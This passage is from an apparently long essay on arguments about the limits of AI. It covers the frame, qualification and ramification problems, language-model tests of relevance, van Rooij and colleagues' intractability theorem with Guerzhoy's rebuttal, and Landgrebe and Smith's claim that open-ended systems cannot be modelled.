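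Reiter called this "a simple solution (sometimes)" in his paper's title. Soutchanski explains that it works only if actions happen one at a time, take no time and have predictable results, and if the writer has already worked out all their indirect effects. A kitchen doesn't meet these conditions, because the kettle cools while the robot does something else, and a toddler also acts. Later versions handle many of these complications, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the narrow technical problem is "more-or-less solved".

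A short description can still be slow to use. In *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, Thielscher (1999) distinguished the representational frame problem, which successor-state axioms solve, from an inferential one. A program that uses the axioms to carry 1,000 facts one by one through ten actions does 10,000 small calculations, nearly all of which show that nothing changed. Most programs in the logical tradition avoid this with what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the few entries an action affects and leave the rest of the database alone. But if a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard and updates only the cup's position, the database will have the wrong position for a spoon that was in the cup.

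### Preconditions and side effects that nobody wrote down

A robot also needs to know when an action will work. McCarthy and Hayes listed things that could go wrong with their telephone call: the page with the number may be missing, the caller may be blind, the phone company may have printed the wrong number, or the person at the other end may suddenly fall ill. Someone writing the description could add a condition to exclude each of these, but could always think of another thing that might go wrong, a difficulty known as the qualification problem.

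McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) illustrates the difficulty of describing a situation completely with the puzzle of getting three missionaries and three cannibals across a river in a rowboat that holds two. McCarthy imagined a dunce who proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor rules out. If bridges are excluded, the dunce suggests a helicopter. When he hears the intended solution, he objects that the boat may leak or a sea monster may swallow it. No one could list everything that could stop a boat from crossing, just as no one could list everything a boat could be used for.

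McCarthy's remedy was to write that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it, and to let the program assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the facts it has. If the program is told that the boat leaks, and has a rule about leaks, it withdraws the conclusion that the boat can cross. He called this form of default reasoning circumscription. He didn't think probabilities could replace it, because people start rowing without considering whether a sea monster might stop them, so they never assign that a probability.

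Circumscription makes the list of qualifications much less of an obstacle, since the writer can start with a few and add more later. But as McCarthy acknowledged, the program's conclusions are only as good as the facts it takes into account. A robot that hasn't been told that boiling water can crack thin glass will pour hot tea into a thin glass. Soutchanski's course ignores "minor" qualifications, a practical approach that works as long as they really are minor.

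Indirect effects cause a similar difficulty, called the ramification problem. In an example from *Ramification and Causality* (Thielscher, 1997), somebody flips a light switch and the room goes dark. Somebody else then walks into a chair, which falls into a television, which implodes and sets off the fire alarm. A person writing down the effects of flipping a light switch would not include the fire alarm.

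General rules about how things depend on each other can lead to strange conclusions. Thielscher considers a circuit in which a bulb is on exactly when two switches are closed. If the second switch is already closed and somebody closes the first, the bulb could come on, which satisfies the rule. But the rule is also satisfied if the bulb stays off and the second switch springs open, and nothing in the logic makes that outcome less acceptable. Thielscher therefore adds statements that give the direction of causation, such as "closing the first switch turns the bulb on if the second switch is closed". The program works out the direct effect of an action and then applies these statements one at a time until the result is consistent.

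This also saves a lot of writing. Suppose one main switch controls n bulbs that each have their own switch. Spelling out the full result of flipping the main switch for every combination of switches would take 2^(n+1) laws, which is 2,048 for ten bulbs and over two billion for 30. Four causal statements per bulb describe the same results, so 40 are enough for ten bulbs and 120 for 30. As with the adder circuit, describing the parts and how they connect avoids the exponential count. But somebody still has to supply the connections, and the program will predict the fire alarm only if its description links darkness to accidents.

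### How long the reasoning takes

Even a complete and correct description is useless to a program that cannot reason with it in time. Tom Bylander analysed a simple form of planning in which a finite list of yes-or-no facts describes the world, the program knows all of them at the start, and every action has fixed preconditions and effects. In 1994 he showed that deciding whether any plan reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate (polynomial) amount of memory and unlimited time. Those problems include everything in NP, and most computer scientists believe they also include harder ones. The result holds even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects.

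Planning can be harder than timetabling partly because a plan can be too long to check quickly. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the task is to move a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The puzzle can be described on one page, but the shortest solution for 30 discs has 2^30 − 1 moves, or about 1.07 billion.

Reasoning can be slow even without planning. In the 1980s, Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman studied how long a program needs to decide whether one description is a special case of another. In one small language, a writer can define "a cupboard whose contents are all fragile", and the time grows at most with the square of the length of the descriptions. Adding a single feature, which allows definitions such as "a cupboard whose glass contents are all fragile", makes the problem NP-hard. They concluded that the designer of a language for knowledge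 has to trade what it can express against how quickly a program can reason in it.

Soutchanski describes the same trade-off for checking whether an action is possible. If the action's preconditions can combine facts about objects in any way, the check is NP-complete. If the preconditions link objects in chains or branches but never in a loop, the check is fast. For example, "a free shelf in a cupboard near the sink" is a chain that links the shelf to the cupboard and the cupboard to the sink.

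All these results concern the worst case, and programs routinely solve planning problems with far more possible states than anyone could search. The lecture slides *The Situation Calculus and the Frame Problem* cite algorithms that "scale up reasonably well" as a reason to study this kind of planning. In a common method, the program first plans as if actions never undo anything. When the robot moves a plate from the cupboard to the table, the plate counts as being in both places. A plan is easy to find under this assumption, and its length is a rough estimate of how far the robot really is from its goal. The program then tries the actions that seem to bring the robot closest to its goal.

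Jörg Hoffmann, who developed an influential planner of this type with Bernhard Nebel, later studied why the method works so well. He proved that in many standard test problems, the estimate rarely leads the search to a state from which every step seems to move away from the goal. Such problems also tend to have solutions that are easy to find but inefficient. For example, a single lorry can deliver any number of parcels by taking them one at a time, although finding the shortest route for all of them is NP-hard.

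Household tasks are probably more like delivering parcels than like the Tower of Hanoi, since people manage them without planning a billion moves ahead. But in the standard test problems, the program starts with a correct list of the relevant facts, so solving them doesn't show how a robot could produce that list.

### Knowing what is relevant

Philosophers took over the name "frame problem" for the difficulty of producing that list. The best-known illustration is from Daniel Dennett's 1984 essay "Cognitive Wheels". A robot has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The battery is on a wagon, so the robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot had that fact in its database but hadn't inferred that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that works out the consequences of its actions. The bomb goes off just after this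 robot has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot labels each consequence as relevant or irrelevant, and the bomb goes off while it is still going through thousands of irrelevant ones.

Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". In his view, anything a person knows could matter to any decision, so nobody can decide in advance which facts a program should consider. A search engine takes a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but such a fast index doesn't help until somebody realises that bananas and mandolins matter.

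Fodor also attacked the default assumption that most things stay the same, using a deliberately silly example. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes every particle in the universe. The default works only if the writer has chosen sensible concepts, and logic doesn't supply them. This is close to the point of the no-free-lunch theorems.

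Dreyfus argued that what is relevant depends on context. A robot that takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea needs to notice that it can now fill the cup, while one that is cleaning the cupboard needs to notice the bare patch of shelf. A programmer could write down what is relevant in each context, but the robot would then have to recognise which context it was in. To do that, it would have to pick out the relevant features of the scene, which depend on a broader context, and so on without end. Dreyfus thought that people avoid this regress because they don't start from a neutral list of facts. Long practice and having a body make some things stand out to them immediately. He argued that programs that played chess or worked in miniature worlds avoided it only because their designers had fixed in advance what could be relevant.

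Some researchers deny that these puzzles have much to do with the original frame problem. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls the philosophers' objections "merely superficially related" to it. The name may not fit these puzzles, but a robot next to a bomb still faces them.

McDermott's more substantial reply was that people also overlook consequences, as beginners at chess do, so a machine only has to be right often enough. Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to choose what to overlook. He was right that engineers still have to work that out, but McDermott's point weakens the claim that they can't. Guerzhoy classifies Fodor's argument as a claim that human-level thinking may be intractable, and notes that Fodor doesn't claim that people always solve the exact problem. If people get by with approximations, the difficulty of the exact problem is no obstacle to a machine that approximates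 as well as they do.

Murray Shanahan and Bernard Baars proposed in 2005 that the brain relies on many specialised processes working at the same time, rather than a central process that sifts through everything. Each responds to its own kind of information, and they compete for a "global workspace" that broadcasts the winner's contribution to all the others. The smell of gas can then interrupt someone making tea, even if they never asked themselves whether gas was relevant. This would explain how the brain could compute relevance quickly. It doesn't explain how each process comes to respond to the right things, though evolution and learning are the natural candidates.

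Dreyfus didn't think his argument ruled out every kind of machine. In 1988, he and his brother Stuart discussed neural networks as a serious alternative to written rules, but doubted that a network would learn to generalise as people do unless it resembled the human brain in size, architecture and initial connections.

### Brooks's robots without a description

In "Intelligence without Representation" (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed doing away with the internal description altogether. A robot that looks where the cup is each time it reaches has no record of the cup's position to keep up to date. Brooks built his robots from layers that each connected sensors directly to motors. On one early robot, the bottom layer steered the robot away from anything its sonar detected, the next made it wander in random directions, and a third sent it toward distant places. The layers had no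 shared map or central planner. Another robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drink cans from people's desks. Its arm started reaching when its wheels stopped, and its hand closed when something broke a light beam between its fingers.

These robots coped with cluttered offices full of moving people, which earlier robots that reasoned from a description handled slowly or not at all. This is good evidence that a machine can act in a messy environment without anyone writing a description of it. But a person still decided that the hand should respond to a broken light beam. Dreyfus, who sympathised with the approach, objected that Brooks's robots respond only to "fixed isolable features of the environment" and therefore "finesse rather than solve the frame problem".

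David Kirsh also objected in 1991 that many tasks depend on things a robot cannot currently sense. A purely reactive robot wouldn't turn back for an oven it had left on in another room, or put cake aside for a guest who is coming tomorrow. A robot needs some internal record to do either, though not necessarily one made of sentences.

### Whether language models have the frame problem

McCarthy and Hayes mentioned that programmers could get an intelligent program without solving their philosophical problems, by letting programs mutate and compete in a demanding environment until intelligence evolved. They expected their own approach to succeed sooner, and warned that a program whose designer didn't understand it might get out of control. Training a neural network avoids the same work, though it is not evolution, because nobody writes frame axioms for a language model.

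The narrow frame problem, in its original form, doesn't arise for a language model, because the model has no database of separate sentences to update. The problem of relevance does arise, and a transformer deals with it partly through attention, which computes how much weight each word in a text should give to every earlier word. A text of 10,000 words has about 50 million pairs of words, which a modern chip can process easily, and doubling the length only quadruples the number. So the model can process the whole text without an exponential search, and training rather than a programmer determines what gets weight. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that considering everything must take too long. But the weights may still be wrong, and the fact that matters may be missing from both the text and what the model learned.

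In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) tested 13 models on a task meant to capture the frame problem. Each model played a city guide and received ten facts, including a broken-down car, an apartment building about to collapse, train delays and mimosa in bloom. It had to say which facts affected a visitor's route to the library, then revise the route after a path closed and the visitor asked to go on to a museum by train. Out of 60 points, OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, GPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. The nine small open models scored between 0 and 28. Further training to follow instructions raised the score of one of these, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, from 5.4 to 27.8.

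Oka suggests that some models may be acquiring the abilities needed to respond to the frame problem, but the test is weak evidence for this. It used one prompt, with five attempts per model, and GPT-4o graded all the answers, including its own. The prompt contained no map, so there was no correct route to compare the answers with. More importantly, the model was given a list of ten facts and had to say which ones to ignore, whereas Dennett's robots failed because nobody had given them such a list.

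A 2024 experiment by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple is more informative, because its questions have right answers and contain no warning that anything is irrelevant. They added an irrelevant remark to school arithmetic problems. In one, somebody picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Such remarks reduced the models' accuracy by up to 65%. The models could easily read the whole problem but gave weight to the wrong part, so the failure was in their learned sense of what is relevant rather than in computing time. Much stronger models have appeared since.

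Language models may also help the older kind of program. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) argues that they can't make or check plans on their own, but recommends them as a source of knowledge for systems that can. A model trained on text about thin glass and boiling water could propose the missing precondition for a planner to take into account before the robot pours the tea.

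## The claimed proof that human-level AI cannot be learned from data

Training a model spares people from writing frame axioms, but it only helps if training can find a good enough model in a realistic amount of time. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that it cannot. They conclude that any AI system made in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even one coherent part of a mind, such as language. The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy accepts that the mathematics works for one reading of the problem, but argues that this reading isn't about human behaviour.

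### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Each item of her data pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and the data contain no errors, irrelevant details or sampling bias. She can freely use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. They also grant that human thinking is a form of computation, so at least one program that behaves as people do must exist. Real engineers work under much worse conditions, so a proof that Dr. Ingenia must fail would apply to them too.

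To make the task precise, they write everything as strings of zeros and ones. A situation s is a string of n bits, so n measures how complex the situations are. A behaviour b is a string of m bits, and B is the set of all possible behaviours. For each situation, B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might display. The pairs come from a distribution, D. Dr. Ingenia has to find a program, L_A, that describes an algorithm, A, and fits into her computer's memory of K bits. The algorithm is good enough if, for situations that come up at random in D,

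Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

The left side is the probability that the algorithm does something a person might do. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the probability that a random choice does so, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat chance. Dr. Ingenia's method only has to produce a good enough algorithm with probability at least δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) can be tiny, but they must be "non-negligible", meaning at least 1/n^d for large n, for some fixed number d.

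Suppose a kitchen robot has four behaviours (wash, dry, put away and stop) and a person would choose only one of them in each situation. A robot that picks at random is right 25% of the time. If n is 100 and both thresholds are 1/n², Dr. Ingenia needs a robot that is right 25.01% of the time, and her method has to succeed in producing one in only one of every 10,000 attempts. According to the Ingenia theorem, even this is intractable, meaning that no method can do it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

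The theorem holds even if every program that Dr. Ingenia considers is quick to run. This fits the "tractable cognition thesis", which van Rooij has defended since 2008. As *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* explains, people have finite brains and finite time, so a computation of realistic length must be able to produce their abilities. Van Rooij and colleagues therefore claim that finding a program that thinks takes too long, not that running one does.

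### How the proof works

The proof shows that a fast method for Dr. Ingenia's task would also solve Perfect-vs-Chance, a problem that has no fast solution. In Perfect-vs-Chance, the solver receives examples that each pair a string of n bits with a single bit, and must say which of two cases holds, given a guarantee that one of them does. Either a fast program of at most k bits predicts the single bit correctly every time, or no program of that size does better than a coin toss by more than a negligible margin.

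The margin is 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1/2 and n = 10,000, this is about 10^−30, whereas the margin of 1/n² in the robot example would be 10^−8.

Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that telling perfection from guesswork is intractable. As with encryption, a simple rule can produce bits that look like coin tosses to anyone who doesn't know the rule. The proof assumes that fast programs cannot solve every problem in NP, even using random numbers, which is a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP.

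Now suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that met her modest targets. She could treat each string as a situation and each single bit as the right behaviour, set K equal to k, and run her method on the examples. Then she could test the resulting program on fresh examples, repeat the whole process many times, and keep the program with the best score.

If a perfect program exists, her method will find one that beats a coin toss in a reasonable share of the runs. If that share is one in 100, the probability that 500 runs all fail is below 1%. If the program beats a coin toss by one percentage point, 250,000 fresh examples are plenty to distinguish this from luck. If no good program exists, nothing her method produces will pass the test. She can therefore tell from the best score which case she is in. Every step is fast, so she has a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. That contradicts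 Hirahara's result, so her learning method cannot exist.

### What the theorem would mean for existing systems

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that many AI systems seem impressively human. But they argue that because developers made each system in a limited time, none can have solved an intractable problem, so all of them must be wrong in exponentially many situations. They call these systems "decoys" and expect them to look human in casual tests but fail rigorous ones, citing studies in which this happened. They add that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. This makes the claim hard to refute, since any success could be attributed to a lax test.

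They also say that going from trivially simple situations to real ones would take an astronomical amount of time and data. In *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest write that the sun will die before machine learning produces general AI. Exponential growth could make learning take that long. The word "plate" takes 40 bits in a standard text file, and "wash plate" takes 80. If learning time doubled with each bit in the description of a situation, a computer doing a billion steps a second would need 18 minutes for a description as long as "plate" and 38 million years for one as long as "wash plate".

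The theorem shows only that the time eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, and that growth could be much slower than doubling with each bit. If the number of steps were n^(log₂ n), for instance, the same computer would need only 18 minutes for the 80-bit situation. Predicting the next few decades requires knowing how long learning takes for situations of realistic size, which an intractability result doesn't provide.

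Another difficulty is the theorem's low bar for success. Suppose the behaviour is writing the next word in a text, with a vocabulary of 50,000 words. If a person might plausibly write any of 50 words next, a random choice has a 0.1% chance of being one of them. Language models do far better than this on text they haven't seen, yet van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard.

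The theorem is about what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at one length doesn't contradict it. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't imply that existing systems fail at the lengths people use them for.

### Guerzhoy's objection

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) identified a more basic problem with the distribution D. *Computational Brain & Behavior*, the journal that had published the proof, published his objection in 2026.

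When van Rooij and colleagues describe Dr. Ingenia's task in words, D is human behaviour. But in the proof, her method has to work on whatever examples Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, and those may have nothing to do with people. A method that learns human behaviour well might fail on these other examples. It then couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence would cause no contradiction, and the proof doesn't rule it out.

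The proof works if D can be any distribution, and according to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix requires a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". But then the theorem is about learning arbitrary functions from examples, and computer scientists have known since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984 that some functions are not learnable. If D has to be a distribution of human behaviour, the theorem would be much more interesting, but van Rooij and colleagues haven't proved it.

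Human behaviour is far from arbitrary. In Guerzhoy's example, people playing chess follow the rules of the game, which excludes a huge number of conceivable distributions before learning starts. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, a result about all possible patterns doesn't establish what a method can do with the patterns that actually occur.

He also argues that the same proof would rule out learning to label photographs, which engineers have already made networks do. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs with labels that people chose. If the photograph is treated as the situation and the label as the behaviour, the mathematics stays the same, so learning to label ImageNet should also be intractable. But in 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network to sort such photographs into 1,000 categories, and its first guess was right about 60% of the time,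 compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

### The authors' best defence

Van Rooij and Guest don't discuss Guerzhoy's objection when they restate the theorem. Van Rooij also didn't soften the conclusion in a 2026 Radboud University press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, which quotes her as saying that technology companies won't even get close to human-level cognition, however many resources they use.

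But a footnote in a preprint of van Rooij and Guest's article suggests a defence. It says that the theorem rules out predicting human performance "in a domain-general sense", and that AI may still predict or mimic people on clearly bounded tasks. Labelling photographs is presumably such a task, so success with ImageNet wouldn't count against the theorem.

The 2024 paper explains why general cognition might be different. In principle, people can think infinitely many distinct thoughts and, with pen and paper, carry out any computation. Human behaviour might therefore include patterns as hard to learn as those in Perfect-vs-Chance.

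This is a reasonable argument that human behaviour is harder to learn than photograph labels, but it isn't part of the proof. The formal version of Dr. Ingenia's task doesn't require the situations to come from many domains, and neither does Perfect-vs-Chance. Van Rooij and colleagues would need a new theorem that uses the generality of human thought, and Guerzhoy describes several obstacles to proving one.

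The argument would first need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, because a proof cannot connect Perfect-vs-Chance to behaviour described only in words. Calling human behaviour "almost" arbitrary wouldn't help, since it is highly structured.

They might instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable. For example, people can encrypt a message with a one-time pad, which means shifting each letter by a secret random amount and never using the same random numbers again. No machine could learn to predict the encrypted message without the pad. But another person couldn't either, so the machine's failure wouldn't show that it was below human level.

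Guerzhoy makes a similar point about pen and paper. The computation may be much easier to learn if the training data include a person's intermediate steps, and a learning problem that leaves them out may be unnatural. He also doubts that people carry out arbitrary algorithms. They may mostly use algorithms already published as computer code, which a system could probably learn tractably if the code were in its training data. A successful repair of the proof would have to identify behaviour that is both unlearnable and interesting in its own right.

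Finally, a new proof would have to account for inductive bias. Convolutional networks look for the same local patterns all over an image, and they learn unusually well from photographs because photographs contain such patterns. Some other bias might suit human behaviour equally well. Guerzhoy admits that nobody may ever find one, but he knows of no proof that finding it is impossible.

Van Rooij and colleagues also try to rule out building a mind from parts that each handle a narrow task. They argue that if engineers could tractably make and combine the parts, then they could tractably make the whole, which the theorem excludes. The inference is valid, but it assumes that the theorem applies to human cognition, so it has the same gap as the original proof.

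Dr. Ingenia's task also differs from building general AI. She succeeds only to the extent that her algorithm does what people would do, and she learns about the task only from examples of their behaviour. Developers can use other kinds of feedback. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess using only the rules and games against itself, and it came to play better than any person. Even a proof that imitating people is intractable wouldn't rule out a machine that learned to do their work in some other way.

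### Where the proof fits among sceptical arguments

In his 2026 classification of arguments against language models, Guerzhoy calls the Ingenia argument a textbook example of a claim about learning. The argument's assumption is that a program with human abilities exists and runs fast enough, and its conclusion is only that no one can find that program from a feasible amount of data.

Other arguments are harder to classify. The physicist Roger Penrose argued against AI using Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that no consistent formal system of a certain kind can prove every truth of arithmetic. Guerzhoy reads him as claiming either that no ordinary computer could do what people do, or that human thought isn't the kind of process such a computer can carry out. Guerzhoy also thinks the psychologist Gary Marcus's demand for symbolic reasoning could mean either that current networks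 can't represent such reasoning, or that it is intractable for any neural network.

Guerzhoy classifies the phrase "stochastic parrots", which Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021, as a claim about what language models can represent. He takes it to compare them to n-gram models, which predict the next word from how often short sequences of words have occurred. An n-gram model that looks at a fixed number of words cannot add arbitrarily long numbers. Guerzhoy suggests that the same comparison may explain why van Rooij and colleagues believe that learning needs exponentially many examples. A system that had to see every sequence of words would need that many, but language models can handle sequences they have never seen.

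Guerzhoy also distinguishes the claim that something is intractable, which needs a proof, from the weaker claim that it may be, which can be a conjecture. Van Rooij and colleagues' paper supports at most the weaker claim, though they assert the stronger one. In Guerzhoy's view, the formal statement was still valuable because it allowed him to locate the flaw. A mistake is much easier to find in a definition of D than in a general remark about how complex people are.

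### What evolution and childhood add

Guerzhoy's argument from evolution does not rule out that something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he adds that a selection effect could explain it. Creatures that can ask how intelligence evolved exist only where it did, so they would find that evolution had succeeded on their own planet even if it had failed on nearly all others.

His argument is also weak because intractability concerns how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size, and evolution solved the problem at only one size. Somebody who has moved 20 discs in the Tower of Hanoi, for example, hasn't found a short solution for 100. So evolution could have produced human brains without any exponentially unlikely event, even if the general problem is intractable.

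For engineers, the amount of computation evolution used to produce human intelligence matters more. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a forum post, treats evolution as an upper limit on the difficulty of devising algorithms for general reasoning, since mutation and selection produced them in a one-litre brain that uses very little power. That limit is extremely high. In 2020, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated that animal nervous systems did about 10^41 operations over the course of evolution. A computer that does a billion billion operations a second would need about three million billion years to match that. If only one suitable planet in a million produces creatures that talk, the expected computation needed to repeat the process is a million times higher.

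Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020), in *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, question whether evolution removes the difficulty. Choosing a rational action is intractable in some cases, and a common explanation of how people manage is that evolution gave them good shortcuts. But evolution had to find those shortcuts, and that search may be intractable too.

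Engineers don't have to repeat evolution, however. They understand some of what they are doing, and their training data come from people whom evolution has already shaped. These advantages may enormously reduce the work required, although we can't tell from the evolutionary record by how much.

Children are better evidence that human behaviour can be learned. More than 100 million are born each year, and most of them learn to talk, reason and wash dishes within two decades. A child's brain is therefore a system that learns human behaviour in a realistic time. This doesn't contradict the Ingenia theorem, because a child could not learn Perfect-vs-Chance patterns either. The child is a real example of the kind of learner Guerzhoy describes, which suits one structured distribution and fails on others.

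The child starts with whatever inductive bias evolution provided, and engineers have to find a substitute. The human genome's three billion or so letters would fit in less than a gigabyte, so the inherited part of that bias has a fairly short description. But a short description can still be extremely hard to find, as Perfect-vs-Chance illustrates.

### What the theorem establishes

The Ingenia theorem does rule out a fast universal learner. If the usual assumptions about NP hold, no method that runs in a reasonable time can do even slightly better than chance on every pattern that a short, fast program could produce, even when given perfect examples. More memory and better algorithms wouldn't change this. So the argument that general AI is inevitable because neural networks can learn any pattern from enough data relies on a false premise.

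Van Rooij and colleagues were mainly attacking claims that general AI is inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees with them that nobody has proved this. But they go too far in demanding such a proof from anyone who says that the search will succeed in practice. Krizhevsky and his colleagues had no proof that a network could learn to label photographs before they trained one. Researchers can likewise find out whether a network can learn to work in unfamiliar kitchens by training one and testing it in kitchens that weren't in its training data.

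## The argument that open-ended systems cannot be modelled

The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that general AI is permanently out of reach because the world changes in open-ended ways. A robot that passes its tests in a thousand unfamiliar kitchens can cope with kitchens as they are now, but people will keep buying new gadgets, changing their habits and having children. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith claim that nobody will ever build a machine with the general intelligence of a crow, let alone a person. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, a paper dated October 9, 2026, they defend this claim in response to recent progress in AI.

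### What Landgrebe and Smith mean by a complex system

Landgrebe and Smith hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to write software that emulates the human brain and nervous system. Writing it would require a mathematical model that predicts how that system behaves, and they hold that nobody can build such a model of a complex system like the brain.

Landgrebe and Smith distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour engineers can predict with equations. A nuclear reactor under control is a logic system, even though it has thousands of parts. In a review of their book, the philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023) lists the seven features that they think make a system complex. Its parts and boundaries change over time, different kinds of part interact in different ways, and all the basic physical forces act in it together. A supply of energy keeps it from settling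 down, its behaviour depends on its context, and tiny differences at the start grow into large ones. It is also non-ergodic, which means roughly that averages don't predict its course. Examples include the weather, the stock market and, presumably, a family making breakfast.

People can model parts of open-ended systems. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), Landgrebe and Smith liken the best a machine could do to a weather forecast, which only partly emulates the weather. But they think nobody can obtain an "adequate" model, one good enough for engineers to build a machine that meets its requirements.

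Landgrebe and Smith say faster computers wouldn't help, because a computer can only run a model that somebody has already found. Their claim differs from the results about planning and logic, which concern how long a program takes to reason with a description it already has. They accept that a computer could work out what a complex system will do if people had the right equations and starting conditions, but they deny that anyone can get these, whether by writing them down or by training a network.

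Landgrebe and Smith see the same difficulty in a person's surroundings. Their book cites *One Boy's Day* (1951), in which the psychologists Roger Barker and Herbert Wright took about 450 pages to record one day in the life of a seven-year-old in a small Kansas town. Everything the boy did belonged to a particular setting. They infer that a machine emulating his mind would have to deal with a vast and constantly changing set of environments.

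### Ergodicity and training data

Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average of those two numbers is 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who wins once and loses once is left with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 times their starting wealth, a loss of 10% over two rounds, or about 5% a round.

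The two averages soon diverge widely. If everyone starts with £100, the expected wealth after 100 rounds is about £13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52p left. Only about 14% of players are ahead by then, and a few extremely lucky ones account for most of the average.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning relies on averages in a similarly unsafe way. The theory that justifies trusting a system's average error on past examples assumes that future cases will come from the same distribution. Suppose a robot makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 test cases, an error rate of 1%. If its future cases come from the same distribution, its true error rate is almost certainly between 0.7% and 1.3%. But if a fifth of its cases are of a new kind, and it gets half of those wrong, its error rate rises to 10.8%, and nobody could have predicted this from the original tests. Landgrebe and Smith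 argue that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic, so the cases a system meets in use will always differ from its training data in this way.

They are right that a low error rate on past data guarantees nothing after such a change, but the system may still work. In the example, four-fifths of the cases are as before, so the error rate couldn't exceed 20.8% even if the robot failed every new one. Engineers have to measure how much harm a real change does, which depends on how large it is and how much of what the system learned still applies.

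The argument also implies that AI should fail at tasks where it has succeeded. Tomorrow's sentences and photographs never come from exactly the same distribution as yesterday's, and human language is complex by Landgrebe and Smith's own definition. Yet in their book they praise AI's "tremendous successes" in translating text and recognising images.

Non-ergodicity doesn't make a process hard to learn. In Peters's gamble, a player's wealth can drift into a range that no player has reached before, but the odds of the next toss stay the same. A learner that predicts the multiplier instead of the wealth therefore faces no change in distribution. It could also learn to play well by staking only a quarter of its wealth in each round, which multiplies that wealth by 1.125 or 0.9 and typically gains about 0.6% a round. Landgrebe and Smith fairly caution that this example is too simple to generalise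 to real complex systems, but if so, something other than non-ergodicity must make those systems hard to model.

### Universal approximation and the simulation of physics

One common reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that neural networks can represent almost anything. In 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved versions of the universal approximation theorem, which states that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs to any desired accuracy. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, some network must approximate it closely.

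Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't establish that training will find this network. They are right, and Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues left the same question open. Landgrebe and Smith also object that the theorem is about a fixed function over a fixed range, whereas the inputs from a complex system keep shifting, and there may be no stable function to approximate.

The point about stability is weaker than it looks. The right place for a cup may change from one day to the next, but something must have happened in between, such as somebody putting up a new shelf. If the function's input includes what the robot has already seen, the same function can give a different answer each day.

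Another reply draws on a principle the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985, that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is such a system, so in principle the computer could simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith, who also think that the mind is physical, respond that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They add that simulating the brain would require the starting state of about 10^26 interacting particles and a description of everything around the brain, and that nobody could measure all of this. Even an exact simulation, they say, would reproduce just one course of events and wouldn't predict an open-ended environment.

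The argument from physics only has to show that some program could do what a brain does. Nobody will build general AI by measuring 10^26 particles, but the argument doesn't require that. Landgrebe and Smith largely concede that such a program could exist when they say that the obstacle is finding the model. A simulated brain also wouldn't have to predict its environment any better than a real one does. Their remaining claim, that people can never find a suitable program, resembles one that van Rooij and colleagues tried to prove, but Landgrebe and Smith don't attempt a proof.

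### Whether a general AI needs such a model

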